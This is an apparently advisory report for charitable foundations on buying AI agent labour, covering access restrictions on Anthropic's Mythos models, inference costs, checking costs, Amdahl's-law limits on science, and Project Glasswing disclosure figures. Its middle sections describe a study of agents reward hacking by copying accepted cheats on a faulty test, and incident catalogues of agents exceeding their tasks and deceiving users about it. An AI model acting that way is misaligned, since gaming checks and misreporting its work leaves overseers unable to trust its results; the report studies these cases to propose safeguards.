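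Access could also disappear. The South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reports that in early June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the only way to comply was to switch off both Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5 for every customer. The company's other models stayed available.

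Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, could still use the preview version during the interruption, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access. Two weeks later the government restored access for more than 100 "trusted" American organisations, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access began to return on 1 July. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, reported that in exchange for the lifting of the order, Anthropic had promised to search for security risks and deal with them, tell the authorities about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models.

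Losing access to a model for nineteen days would be a nuisance for most charities, but it would also take up about 5% of a one-year crunch time. A foundation outside the United States might well have waited longer. The obvious precaution is to design the work so that agents can also run on a second company's model, and to test that model in advance. Both models may be American, though, so this would protect a European foundation less well against the US government's decisions than against one company's.

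Since then Anthropic has widened access but still requires approval. In October it set up three levels of access for security professionals who pass its checks, and at the end of November it extended the latest version, Mythos 5.2, to approved American public-sector teams, as it announced in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026). *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from the software directory TrustList, lists access routes for approved security and life-science organisations, but none for general office or software work. For that work, customers can use one of Anthropic's Opus models or Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with safeguards on cyber and biological tasks.

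A charity with few technical staff loses nothing by using the public version for a translation project or a help desk for benefit claimants. If it wants to search for flaws in hospital software, the safeguards may block part of the work, and it will probably need a partner that has already passed the checks.

### Whether the price will stay within reach

In 2026, at least, getting permission to use the strongest cyber model has been harder than paying for it. TrustList lists Mythos 5.2 at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, less than a third of what Anthropic charged for the preview in April. An agent that reads two million tokens of code and writes 200,000 would have cost $75 at the old price and costs $24 at the new one.

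That could change in crunch time, when companies may want their chips for training. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra suggested two ways to prepare.

A foundation could buy chips, rent them to businesses in normal times, and take them back to run agents in crunch time. To run the latest model, it would also need an agreement with an AI company, which might refuse to let its model run on hardware it doesn't control because of the risk of theft or misuse. The foundation could instead use a model that anyone can download, but that would probably be weaker. The foundation would also need electricity, a building and engineers, and would have to replace the chips as they aged. This is an unusual business for a charity, and smaller funders should probably avoid it.

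A foundation could also hold shares that should rise with the price of compute, such as Nvidia's. Suppose it sets aside $100 million for inference and the price of inference then rises fivefold. If it kept the money in cash, it could buy only 20% of the work it had planned. If it had put half into shares that also rose fivefold, it would have $300 million and could buy 60%. If the shares only doubled, it would have $150 million and could buy 30%. Share prices reflect what investors expect over many years, so they may rise long before compute gets expensive. They may also fall in a general panic just when the foundation needs to sell. Shares also don't help if the company that provides inference won't sell it to the foundation.

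The OpenAI Foundation already has an imperfect version of this hedge, because its OpenAI shares will probably rise if AI labour becomes very valuable. But OpenAI buys a huge amount of compute, so higher chip prices could raise its costs and lower the value of its shares. Since the Foundation controls OpenAI, it might do better to negotiate now for a fixed amount of inference on the company's best models, at a price set in advance. That would deal with both of Cotra's obstacles, as long as the agreement was specific enough to bind OpenAI even when it badly wanted the chips back. The agreement would still not protect the Foundation from a government order like the one in June.

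### What an accepted result costs

Once the agents are running, they produce good work and bad work, and someone has to tell the difference. A simple formula, meant only as an illustration, shows what this does to the budget:

cost per accepted result = (AI cost + human checking cost) / share accepted

The foundation pays both costs for every attempt, whether or not the attempt succeeds, so it divides them by the share of attempts that succeed to get the cost per accepted result. If checkers accept 80% of attempts, each accepted result takes 1.25 attempts on average.

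Suppose an agent makes one small repair for $3, enough at the November price to read 250,000 tokens of code and write 25,000. An engineer then spends an hour checking the repair, which costs $60, and engineers accept 80% of the repairs they check. Each accepted repair therefore costs $63 divided by 0.8, or $78.75. The table changes one or two of these invented numbers at a time.

| Case | AI cost | Checking cost | Share accepted | Cost per accepted result |
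|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $3 | $60 | 80% | $78.75 |
| AI becomes ten times cheaper | $0.30 | $60 | 80% | about $75.40 |
| AI becomes free | $0 | $60 | 80% | $75.00 |
| Better model at three times the price | $9 | $60 | 95% | about $72.60 |
| Checking takes half the time | $3 | $30 | 80% | $41.25 |

Halving the time it takes to check a repair cuts the foundation's costs by almost half, while a tenfold fall in the price of AI cuts them by less than 5%. The foundation should also be willing to pay three times as much for a model that gets more repairs right, because each failure wastes an hour of an engineer's time. This makes selective access a more serious problem, since a foundation that has to use the second-best model spends more on checking.

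*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on real professional tasks, uses the same formula for a worker who keeps asking a model for new drafts until one is good enough. Checking the drafts can take much of that worker's time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a critique of claims about the time AI saves, reports that for one set of GDPval tasks, an expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review someone else's attempt. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes to write a draft, and graders preferred its draft to the expert's own work 39% of the time.

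The GDPval announcement's figure of 100 times the expert's speed counts only the model's own time. When the model drafts repeatedly and the expert reviews each draft, the work goes 1.39 times as fast as it would with the expert alone. If the expert reviews a single draft and redoes the whole task when it fails, the work goes only 1.12 times as fast. GPT-5 is now an old model, and a better one would produce more usable drafts. If 80% were good enough, repeated drafting would make the work about 2.8 times as fast. Even a perfect model that answered instantly could not make it more than 3.7 times as fast, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing the draft.

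These figures slightly understate AI's value, because many failed drafts need only a correction and *GDPval* leaves out the time someone would normally spend reviewing a human's work. They also overstate it in one respect, because they assume reviewers never miss a mistake. If one in ten accepted repairs only looked right, the foundation in the example would pay $87.50 for each real one, and a hospital would believe it had fixed a flaw that was still open.

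The formula also gives a reason to doubt the move from salaries to inference. If the foundation spent $1 billion at the example's starting prices, about $48 million would go on AI and $952 million, or 95%, on nearly 10,000 engineers working full time for a year. Open Philanthropy was spending 80% or more on salaries. For inference to take 80%, each $60 of checking would have to cover $240 of AI work. That might be realistic for a mathematical proof, where agents can search for weeks and a computer can check the answer in minutes. For small software repairs, it would require much faster checking, or long jobs that an engineer could judge by one short test at the end.

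A charity with one programmer should therefore work out how many hours that person has for checking before it decides how much AI labour to buy. If the programmer can spare ten hours a week, the charity can check ten repairs and will accept about eight, at an AI cost of $30. Doubling its AI budget would only leave more repairs waiting to be checked. It would gain more by choosing work that its existing staff can judge quickly. For example, a refugee charity whose caseworkers speak Dari can check a Dari translation without hiring anyone.

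Software can do some of the checking first. Suppose only half of the agents' repairs are good, so that each accepted repair costs $126 if engineers check everything. An AI reviewer costing $2 per repair might reject 40 of every 50 bad repairs and mistakenly reject five of every 50 good ones. Engineers would then check 55 of every 100 repairs and accept 45, and each accepted repair would cost about $84. This saving gives foundations a reason to automate as much checking as they can, but agents can learn what an automatic check rewards.

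### When agents copy each other's cheating

Reward hacking is when an AI gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether agents pick it up from each other. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and wrote down the design and predictions of each experiment before running it.

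Each agent had a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test contained a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents could stay honest by handing in a correct program and accepting the failed test, or by pointing out that the test was wrong. A cheating agent wrote code that produced the test's wrong answer.

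Seven percent of agents working alone cheated, while 33% of those in teams cheated in the first round, before they had seen any of their teammates' work. Vaid traced most of the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated when their instructions included that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents when theirs left it out.

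After the first round, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. Of those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Catching a cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and let through only one of 172 cheats, which suggests a reviewer could be useful as a first filter. But the cheats stayed in the record with a "rejected" label, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still cheated. In another experiment, a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. The agents apparently learned from the record both that cheating was allowed and how to do it, and the method still worked after the permission was withdrawn.

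Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one agent planted to cheat. Every agent could see the code of six neighbours, but no label showed whether the system had accepted that code. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating stayed at 12%. In a separate experiment with small teams, warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 82% of agents cheated in that case, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

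These rates don't predict how often agents would cheat on hospital software. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test and no honest way to pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and results differed a lot between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That doesn't settle which company's models to buy, because Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

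The comparisons between labels are more useful to a funder than the overall rates, because Vaid changed only a line or two of the task. They suggest that the same agents could cheat much more or much less depending on how a foundation set up the work. Real test suites contain mistakes too, and a hard repair can put agents in much the same position as an impossible one if the only way they can find to pass is to cheat.

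Several precautions follow, most of them inexpensive. Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after the code passes tests the agents can't see, and that it deliver honest agents' warnings to the others before accepting anything. A foundation could also start a new agent for each job. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Deleting rejected work from the shared record also seems sensible, though nobody has yet tested whether it stops cheating from spreading.

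A charity with few technical staff may not be able to write hidden tests. It can still avoid telling agents that passing the visible tests is enough, and tell them that an honest report of failure is a useful result. It can also run a few agents separately instead of a large team with a shared record. Some agents will then repeat each other's work, but at $3 an attempt this costs little. Finally, it can ask an outside engineer to examine a random sample of 20 accepted results closely before anyone uses the other 500. If one in ten accepted results were a cheat, the sample would have about an 88% chance of containing at least one.

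### Agents that go beyond their instructions

Besides doing poor work, agents can act against the user's intention. OpenAI has published a series of cases in which its own agents misbehaved. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 cases, from several sources, in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to deceive someone about it. The catalogue can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble over the same period, but it does show that a funder can't rely on an agent's own account of what it did.

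If a leading AI company can take months to find or report a serious case, a charity with one IT manager should assume that it might never notice one. Its best protection is to limit the damage an agent can do. Agents that look for flaws in hospital software should work on a sealed-off copy, with invented patient records and no passwords to the live system. They should have a spending limit, and the log of their actions should be kept where they can't edit it. These restrictions make agents less useful, because they can't find flaws that appear only in the live system, but they are usually still worthwhile for a charity that holds medical or immigration records.

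Responsibility is harder to limit. If an agent paid for by a foundation breaks into a system without permission, the system's owner will want to know who is liable, and the charity may have signed the model company's terms without a lawyer. A large foundation could take this burden off small charities by hiring one competent organisation to run the agents for all of them. That organisation would hold the model access, employ the checkers and carry the insurance. This would also spread the cost of good tests over many projects, but a mistake by that organisation would affect every charity at once.

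### Handing over the work

An accepted repair does nothing until someone installs it. By June, Anthropic was describing verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck in cybersecurity. Its original offer had been lopsided, with up to $100 million of credits but only $4 million in cash for open-source security organisations. Most of the launch partners were large companies that could assign their own engineers to the checking, but unpaid maintainers have no such staff. In August the company added a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*).

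Before buying any tokens, a foundation should find the person who will receive the work and ask how much they can handle. If a maintainer can review 20 repairs a week and the agents produce 100, the backlog grows by 80 a week, and an intruder who read it could exploit the flaws that are still unrepaired. The foundation can slow the agents down, pay the maintainer to work more hours, or pay for a second maintainer. The last two resemble ordinary salary grants, and in this example they may well buy more finished repairs than the same money spent on inference.

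The foundation could also pay an intermediary a fixed sum, say $100, for every repair that a hospital installs. The intermediary would have to pay for failed attempts, so it would have good reason to choose its model and checkers carefully. But it would also be tempted to split one repair into three, or to favour trivial flaws that nobody would object to fixing. The foundation would therefore need an independent engineer to review a sample of the installed repairs and judge whether each was worth making.

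## Which parts of a social problem AI can speed up

A hospital may take months to install a software fix that an AI agent wrote in twenty minutes. Most social problems involve both quick and slow steps, so a funder needs to know how long each step takes as well as how good the models are.

A new antibiotic for infections that patients catch in hospital, for example, has to pass through roughly six steps, and AI labour can help with all of them.

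| Step | What AI labour can do | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding ideas | Search the literature, propose and rank molecules | Choosing which ideas deserve a test |
| Analysis | Write code, run statistics and simulations | Checking results, finding missing data |
| Experiment | Design tests and interpret measurements | Growing bacteria, treating and following patients |
| Manufacture | Plan the process and schedule orders | Building a plant, making and testing batches |
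| Agreement | Draft applications, look for acceptable terms | Regulators and governments making up their minds |
| Delivery | Forecast demand, translate instructions | Shipping the drug, training staff |

AI shortens the search for ideas and the analysis most. In the later steps it mainly shortens the planning and paperwork.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes an extreme case. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before the team had published its answer, Penadés put the question to Co-Scientist, one of Google DeepMind's AI agents, which produced five ranked explanations within two days. The first was the team's hypothesis, that some superbugs take tails from viruses and use them to move between host species.

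Google DeepMind says that having that idea at the start would have saved the team years. But Penadés could recognise the right answer because his team had already done the laboratory work. Anyone else would have needed a lot of testing to choose between five plausible explanations.

### How the slow steps limit the gain

A short formula, which computer designers know as Amdahl's law, shows how much faster a whole project goes when AI speeds up part of it:

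speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the project's original time that AI can shorten, and s is how many times faster AI makes that part of the work. The term 1 − p is the share AI can't shorten, and p/s is the time the sped-up part still takes, as a share of the original total.

Suppose a hospital software project takes ten months. Six go to reading code and to writing and testing repairs, which AI can speed up, and four go to maintainers and hospitals accepting and installing the repairs. So p is 0.6. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the six months shrink to 0.6 and the project takes 4.6 months, which is 2.2 times as fast as before. If AI does its part instantly, the project still takes four months, which is 2.5 times as fast as before. Going from tenfold to unlimited speed saves about eighteen days.

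The foundation would do better to shorten the four-month wait. If it halved the wait by paying for staff to install the repairs, the project would take 2.6 months even with the tenfold AI, and would go 3.8 times as fast.

| Share of time AI can shorten | AI twice as fast | AI ten times as fast | AI with unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |
| 60% | 1.4 times | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
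| 90% | 1.8 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 2.0 times | 9.2 times | 100 times |

If finding ideas and analysis take two of the ten years needed to develop an antibiotic, the project belongs in the top row, where improving an already good model hardly matters. The drug would still take eight years at best, so the gain is worthwhile but limited. In the bottom rows, a better model makes an enormous difference, and so does automating the last difficult tenth of the work.

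The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the project still needs the same steps, so it can understate how useful AI is. If better AI predictions raised the share of molecules that pass testing from one in ten to one in five, the foundation would need half as many trials for each successful drug, although each trial would take just as long. AI labour could also let it run fifty projects at once instead of five, if there were enough laboratories and patients.

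### Why AI learns some tasks first

Developers improve a model by having it attempt a task many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed. This works best when success shows up soon and is hard to fake. Cotra's example in the 80,000 Hours interview was code, because a developer can run it and see whether it works. (Vaid's cheating agents are a reminder that "hard to fake" depends on having correct tests.)

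Developers can train a model to write convincing policy papers by using many readers' ratings of how convincing each paper is. Training a model to manage thousands of people and robots through a one-year plan is much harder, because each attempt takes a year and many things besides the model's decisions affect the result. Cotra expects AI to do worse the further a task is from software engineering and machine-learning research. In October 2025, her friends in machine learning were getting far more help from AI in their work than she was with grant decisions.

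AI's capabilities are uneven, but in some areas, such as theoretical physics, they are now very strong. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the researchers found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

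All 50 problems were well defined, meaning a physicist had already decided what to calculate and each calculation had a definite answer. Such problems are the part of physics most like programming, so a funder shouldn't read 49 out of 50 as a score for physics research in general.

Longer projects cost more, but the AI still finishes its share quickly. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on physics research from end to end, reports that GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting averaged 1.73 hours and $26.91 per run. One run in twenty took more than about five hours and cost more than about $91. GPT-6.1 Sol took roughly as long but cost $5.33 on average. If the AI's part of a project takes only an afternoon, speeding it up can save no more than a few hours.

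A correct result may also interest no one. In *Claude-shaped science*, a guest post for Anthropic, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes how he stopped forcing Claude onto his own problems and let it look for ones that suited it. This led to BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. Similar calculations turn up throughout science, so Claude found uses for them in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of these connections were technically correct but scientifically unremarkable, and Schwartz had to bring in experts to steer the work towards questions that mattered in their fields. A foundation that starts from what AI does well, as Cotra suggested it might with mathematics, will need to budget for such experts.

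Patel's question about what the OpenAI Foundation should do has neither a definite answer nor quick feedback. A bad strategy can take years to fail, and even then its supporters may blame something else. In 2026, Ethan Fast tested GPT-5.4 on Patel's open questions, including this one. The model came out in early March. TBPN Digest's *GPT-5.4 lands with strong early reviews but comedy bench still unsolved* (2026) reported that month that it was the first to average more than 50% on a benchmark of business tasks, up from less than 5% for the best models a year earlier. The article also said that developers were enthusiastic, while most business managers were still waiting for a breakthrough.

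OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 models, so a test of GPT-5.4 is poor evidence of what a foundation could buy now. Patel's contest would make it easy to run a new test, because someone could mix new, unlabelled AI essays with the 600 or so human entries and ask the judges to rank them. That would show whether AI can persuade expert judges, but not whether its plans are good.

### Insights that have to come in order

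Cotra sees a limit to how much a well-funded foundation could speed up work on a deep theoretical problem by running more agents. The solution may need three or four insights, each hard to think of without the one before. With 100 agents at work, one of them finds the first insight, and then all 100 start looking for the second. Wiblin pointed to a similar limit within a single agent. A language model writes one token after another, so doubling the chips doesn't necessarily halve the time it takes to finish an answer.

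To illustrate the limit with invented numbers, suppose a theory needs four insights in sequence. An agent takes 50 days on average to find each one, then two days to work it out, check it and explain it to the others. One agent working alone would take about 208 days. If 100 agents search independently, one of them should find each insight in about half a day, so the whole theory takes about ten days. Adding another 9,900 agents only cuts that to about eight days, because each insight still needs two days of work after it is found.

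Parallel work helps a great deal at first, but buying more of it eventually becomes almost pointless. Even this is optimistic, because 100 copies of one model may all have the same blind spot and search the same wrong places. Past a certain point, the foundation should pay for a faster model or quicker checking instead.

Fields differ most in how they check results. A computer can check a formal proof against fixed rules, but a biologist who predicts what a protein does has to make the protein and test it in a living system. If each insight in the example needed a 60-day experiment instead of two days of checking, one agent would take 440 days and 100 agents would take 242, which is less than twice as fast.

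### What scientists report so far

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that this is already happening. The team, from Google, Google DeepMind, MIT FutureTech and several universities, studied more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and about 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models, and surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day, and they said it saved them almost seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research.

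For someone who works 45 hours a week, saving seven hours means doing the same work about 1.18 times as fast. But Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of it checking the AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. If checking takes a quarter of the saved time, the speed-up falls to about 1.13 times.

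About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The scientists also reported a shift towards safer questions, which should worry a foundation that wants AI to open up neglected fields.

These are scientists' own estimates, and people are often bad at judging how much time a tool saves them. The team recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Google also sells the models, so it has a reason to overstate the time they save. It has little reason to exaggerate a backlog, so that result is probably more trustworthy than the seven-hour estimate.

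Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses about 207,000 research sessions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), researchers spend only an estimated 27.6% of their time on data analysis, but it made up 33.7% of the sessions in the Claude app and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Surveyed scientists thought that finding ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results than data analysis did. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists use AI where it already performs well, and much less for the problems they call hardest.

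The economists also had a language model score how well AI could do each research task. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), the top-scoring fifth of tasks got two to four times as much AI use as you would expect from the time spent on them. The bottom fifth, which includes most physical work, got almost none.

Anthropic then modelled how this might affect scientific output, using scenarios based on assumptions, not forecasts. With present abilities, output in statistics and computer science would roughly double. If AI took over every step that isn't physical, it would rise 15- or 16-fold. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) adds that laboratory work holds back biology and chemistry. Under the simple formula, a sixteenfold gain implies that physical steps had taken only about 6% of the time. A biologist who spends half the week at the bench could at most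 double their output, however good the model became.

OpenAI's study, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), suggests that scientists don't yet let AI do much of the work unsupervised. It examined more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. The scientists asked for a clarification, check or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a task needed more expertise. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. All three companies measured use, time and opinion, but none counted discoveries.

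As the backlog of untested ideas grows, choosing between them becomes more valuable. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that the choice should depend on how plausible an idea is, what a test would cost and how much uncertainty the result would remove. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 of 200 ideas, and ten of the 200 are right. If it picked at random, it would find one right idea on average. If an AI ranking put half the right ideas among the top 20, the laboratory would find five with the same equipment and staff.

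A foundation can also pay for more testing. Robots may help, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University who has built virtual automated laboratories, told Hall that real ones can so far run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate, and existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Physics World reports that researchers are calling for AI that helps scientists gather new kinds of data, instead of extracting more from the data they already have. Some of the best uses of a large funder's AI money may therefore involve buying laboratory equipment, such as microscopes.

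### Trials, factories and treaties

Some steps take time however much money people spend on them. If a trial has to show that patients are still well after a year, AI can find suitable patients sooner and analyse the results overnight, but it can't shorten the year of follow-up. Manufacturing also takes time, because a factory needs a building, machines and test batches. Protective equipment and devices that disinfect indoor air don't help against a pandemic until someone has made them and delivered them to the people and buildings that need them.

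Cotra thinks AI could be very helpful in working out what deal would benefit both the United States and China, and how each could enforce it. People from both countries would probably still have to meet, discuss the deal and ratify a decision they felt good about. Before that, the idea has to become familiar enough for politicians to consider it, which Cotra expects to take years. Some of this delay is useful, because a treaty that officials signed quickly on an AI's recommendation might not survive the next election.

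In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that advanced AI will transform society, but expect the pace to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast models improve. They argue that institutions keep society stable in a turbulent period but need serious reform, and that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They are founding a nonprofit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, to study these issues.

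Kapoor and colleagues chart views of AI on two axes: how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks. People who believe in the potential but dismiss the bottlenecks expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues think many heads of AI companies talk like this when they predict a century of progress within a few years. Their own view falls in the "missing quadrant", which takes both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously. It builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that compares AI to electricity and the internet, which also changed the world.

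Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, picks out their example of drug discovery, which AI may well accelerate while clinical trials still take years. The sensible response is for a foundation to ask whether trials could work differently, rather than to keep its money. It might, for instance, pay for a permanent network of hospitals that can start enrolling patients within a week, so that no new trial has to spend months recruiting hospitals first. Neely, who advises organisations, concedes that people who redesign institutions in a hurry may remove controls they later miss.

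The position fits the survey results well, but it describes medicine and government better than mathematics, because a proof doesn't need a minister's approval. The delay varies even for hospital software. A maintainer can accept a repair in a day, while a hospital may want to test the new version for months.

Cotra argues that people often invoke bottlenecks without examining any particular one. In her view, the ones she has examined might keep the economy from growing at 1,000% a year, but they give no reason to think that growth must stay at 2%, or even 10%. She also expects AI to do physical work eventually. She thinks it will probably beat the best human experts at all computer work in the early 2030s, and might control large numbers of robots within a year or two after that. That would speed up factories and some laboratories, but it would do much less to speed up a trial that has to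 wait to see whether patients stay well.

The two sides agree more than they first appear to. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume this leads to superintelligence, and Cotra accepts that people will have to ratify the treaty. They mainly disagree about how many of the slow steps depend on human consent and how many are slow only because nobody has yet built a machine to do them.

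### Using AI to fill its own gaps

AI's uneven capabilities may also be temporary. By Cotra's definition, models in crunch time will be very good at AI research, so people could direct that research at whatever the models still do badly. A foundation might pay for agents to gather training examples for a biodefence model, train the model further, and build software that gives it tools and divides up the work. Cotra thinks this would be possible in most cases, and much more worthwhile once so much AI labour was available.

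Research agents need some way to tell whether a new model is better than the old one. In biodefence, they can eventually use laboratory results. In moral philosophy and grand strategy, AI lags because good feedback is lacking, which also makes it hard for the agents to close the gap. Kapoor and colleagues already see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that people can verify and on open-ended ones. Automated AI research could easily widen it by improving AI fastest on tasks with the clearest scores.

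Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* includes a plan to supply the missing feedback. Forethought wants AI that is good at "macrostrategy", by which it means reasoning about very large questions, such as which new technologies will be dangerous or what rights and institutions digital beings should have. It thinks a deliberate effort could bring such AI forward by three to six months, which is a quarter to half of crunch time if crunch time lasts a year.

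Forethought gives several reasons why judgement of this kind lags behind other skills. Correct answers are hard to produce. The people who normally rate a model's answers may not be good judges, because few humans are good at strategy either. The text that models learn from also contains few examples of excellent strategic thinking. Oesterheld and colleagues have started collecting conceptual arguments rated by thoughtful people, but Forethought thinks useful training would probably need dozens of times as many ratings.

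It suggests an organisation that collects ratings and examples from, say, graduate students in philosophy, and builds tests to distinguish good reasoning from flattery, agreeableness or the avoidance of taboo conclusions. The plan also includes training human managers to get the most from the latest models, inventing a better way than journals and peer review for AI researchers to build on each other's work, and being ready to spend far more than $100 million on inference.

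The ratings would be cheap by comparison. Having three graduate students each spend half an hour on each of 10,000 arguments, at $60 an hour, would cost $900,000, less than 1% of $100 million. A funder could pay for this now, and it seems a good bet even if no result arrives as much as three months sooner, because the inference will be worth little if the models have poor judgement. It would be wise to record where the students disagreed, since a model trained only on their average opinion might learn to sound like a competent philosophy student without learning to be right about the future.

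A foundation can also get some feedback from its old grant files. It could give a model everything its staff knew when they made a decision in 2022, ask for a recommendation, and compare the answer with what the grant had achieved by 2026. The files would have to be unpublished, because otherwise the model might already know the outcome from its training. The foundation would learn little about the applications it had turned down unless it found out what happened to them.

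## What AI has measurably done for public services and societal resilience

A foundation that wants to know whether AI labour is worth buying can now look at results as well as forecasts. It has to distinguish between how much money someone has promised, how much work the AI and its supervisors have finished, and how much people have benefited. OpenAI, for example, has pledged $1 billion of AI access and support to water utilities and other essential services. If a utility used it to repair 50 flaws, the repairs would be finished work, and the benefit would be an attack that failed or water that kept running as a result. Hardly anyone has measured such benefits.

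### What Project Glasswing found and what people fixed

Cyber defence has the fullest records, mainly because of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Partners such as Cloudflare and Mozilla use the restricted Mythos models to search their own software for flaws, while Anthropic searches open-source software. Outsiders can follow only the open-source search in any detail, because companies often repair their own products without announcing each flaw.

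In that search, Claude first produces a candidate, which may be a crash or only a suspicion that some code is unsafe. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the problem, rates how serious it is and writes a report for the software's maintainers. Anthropic also sends some candidates to maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers have asked for every candidate.

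Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so the totals can be compared over about five months.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
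| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%. But Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week over this period and maintainers patched about 23, so the backlog tripled. At about 23 patches a week, the backlog would take almost four years to clear, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. Some of the reports will turn out to be wrong or not worth fixing, so the real backlog is smaller.

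In May, Anthropic said the number of patches was low partly because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. That period has long since ended for the flaws in the May column. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still be unpatched, though some were probably duplicates. The dashboard also doesn't count how many people have installed the patches.

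Most candidates never reach a maintainer. By November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 flaws had been reported to maintainers through the firms. Some of the other confirmed flaws were duplicates. Many were real, but Anthropic says nobody has had the capacity to report them.

### The dispute over 217 fixes

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported a much lower figure of 217 fixes. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, got this figure from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. He counted 5,276 flaws, excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries. Of these, 217 were marked as fixed, 4,866 were with maintainers, and Anthropic had yet to report the other 193.

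Both numbers come from Anthropic. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German article that checks VulnCheck's figures against the dashboard, explains that the 629 counts every reported flaw that maintainers have released a patch for, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The 217 counts only ledger entries marked "fixed".

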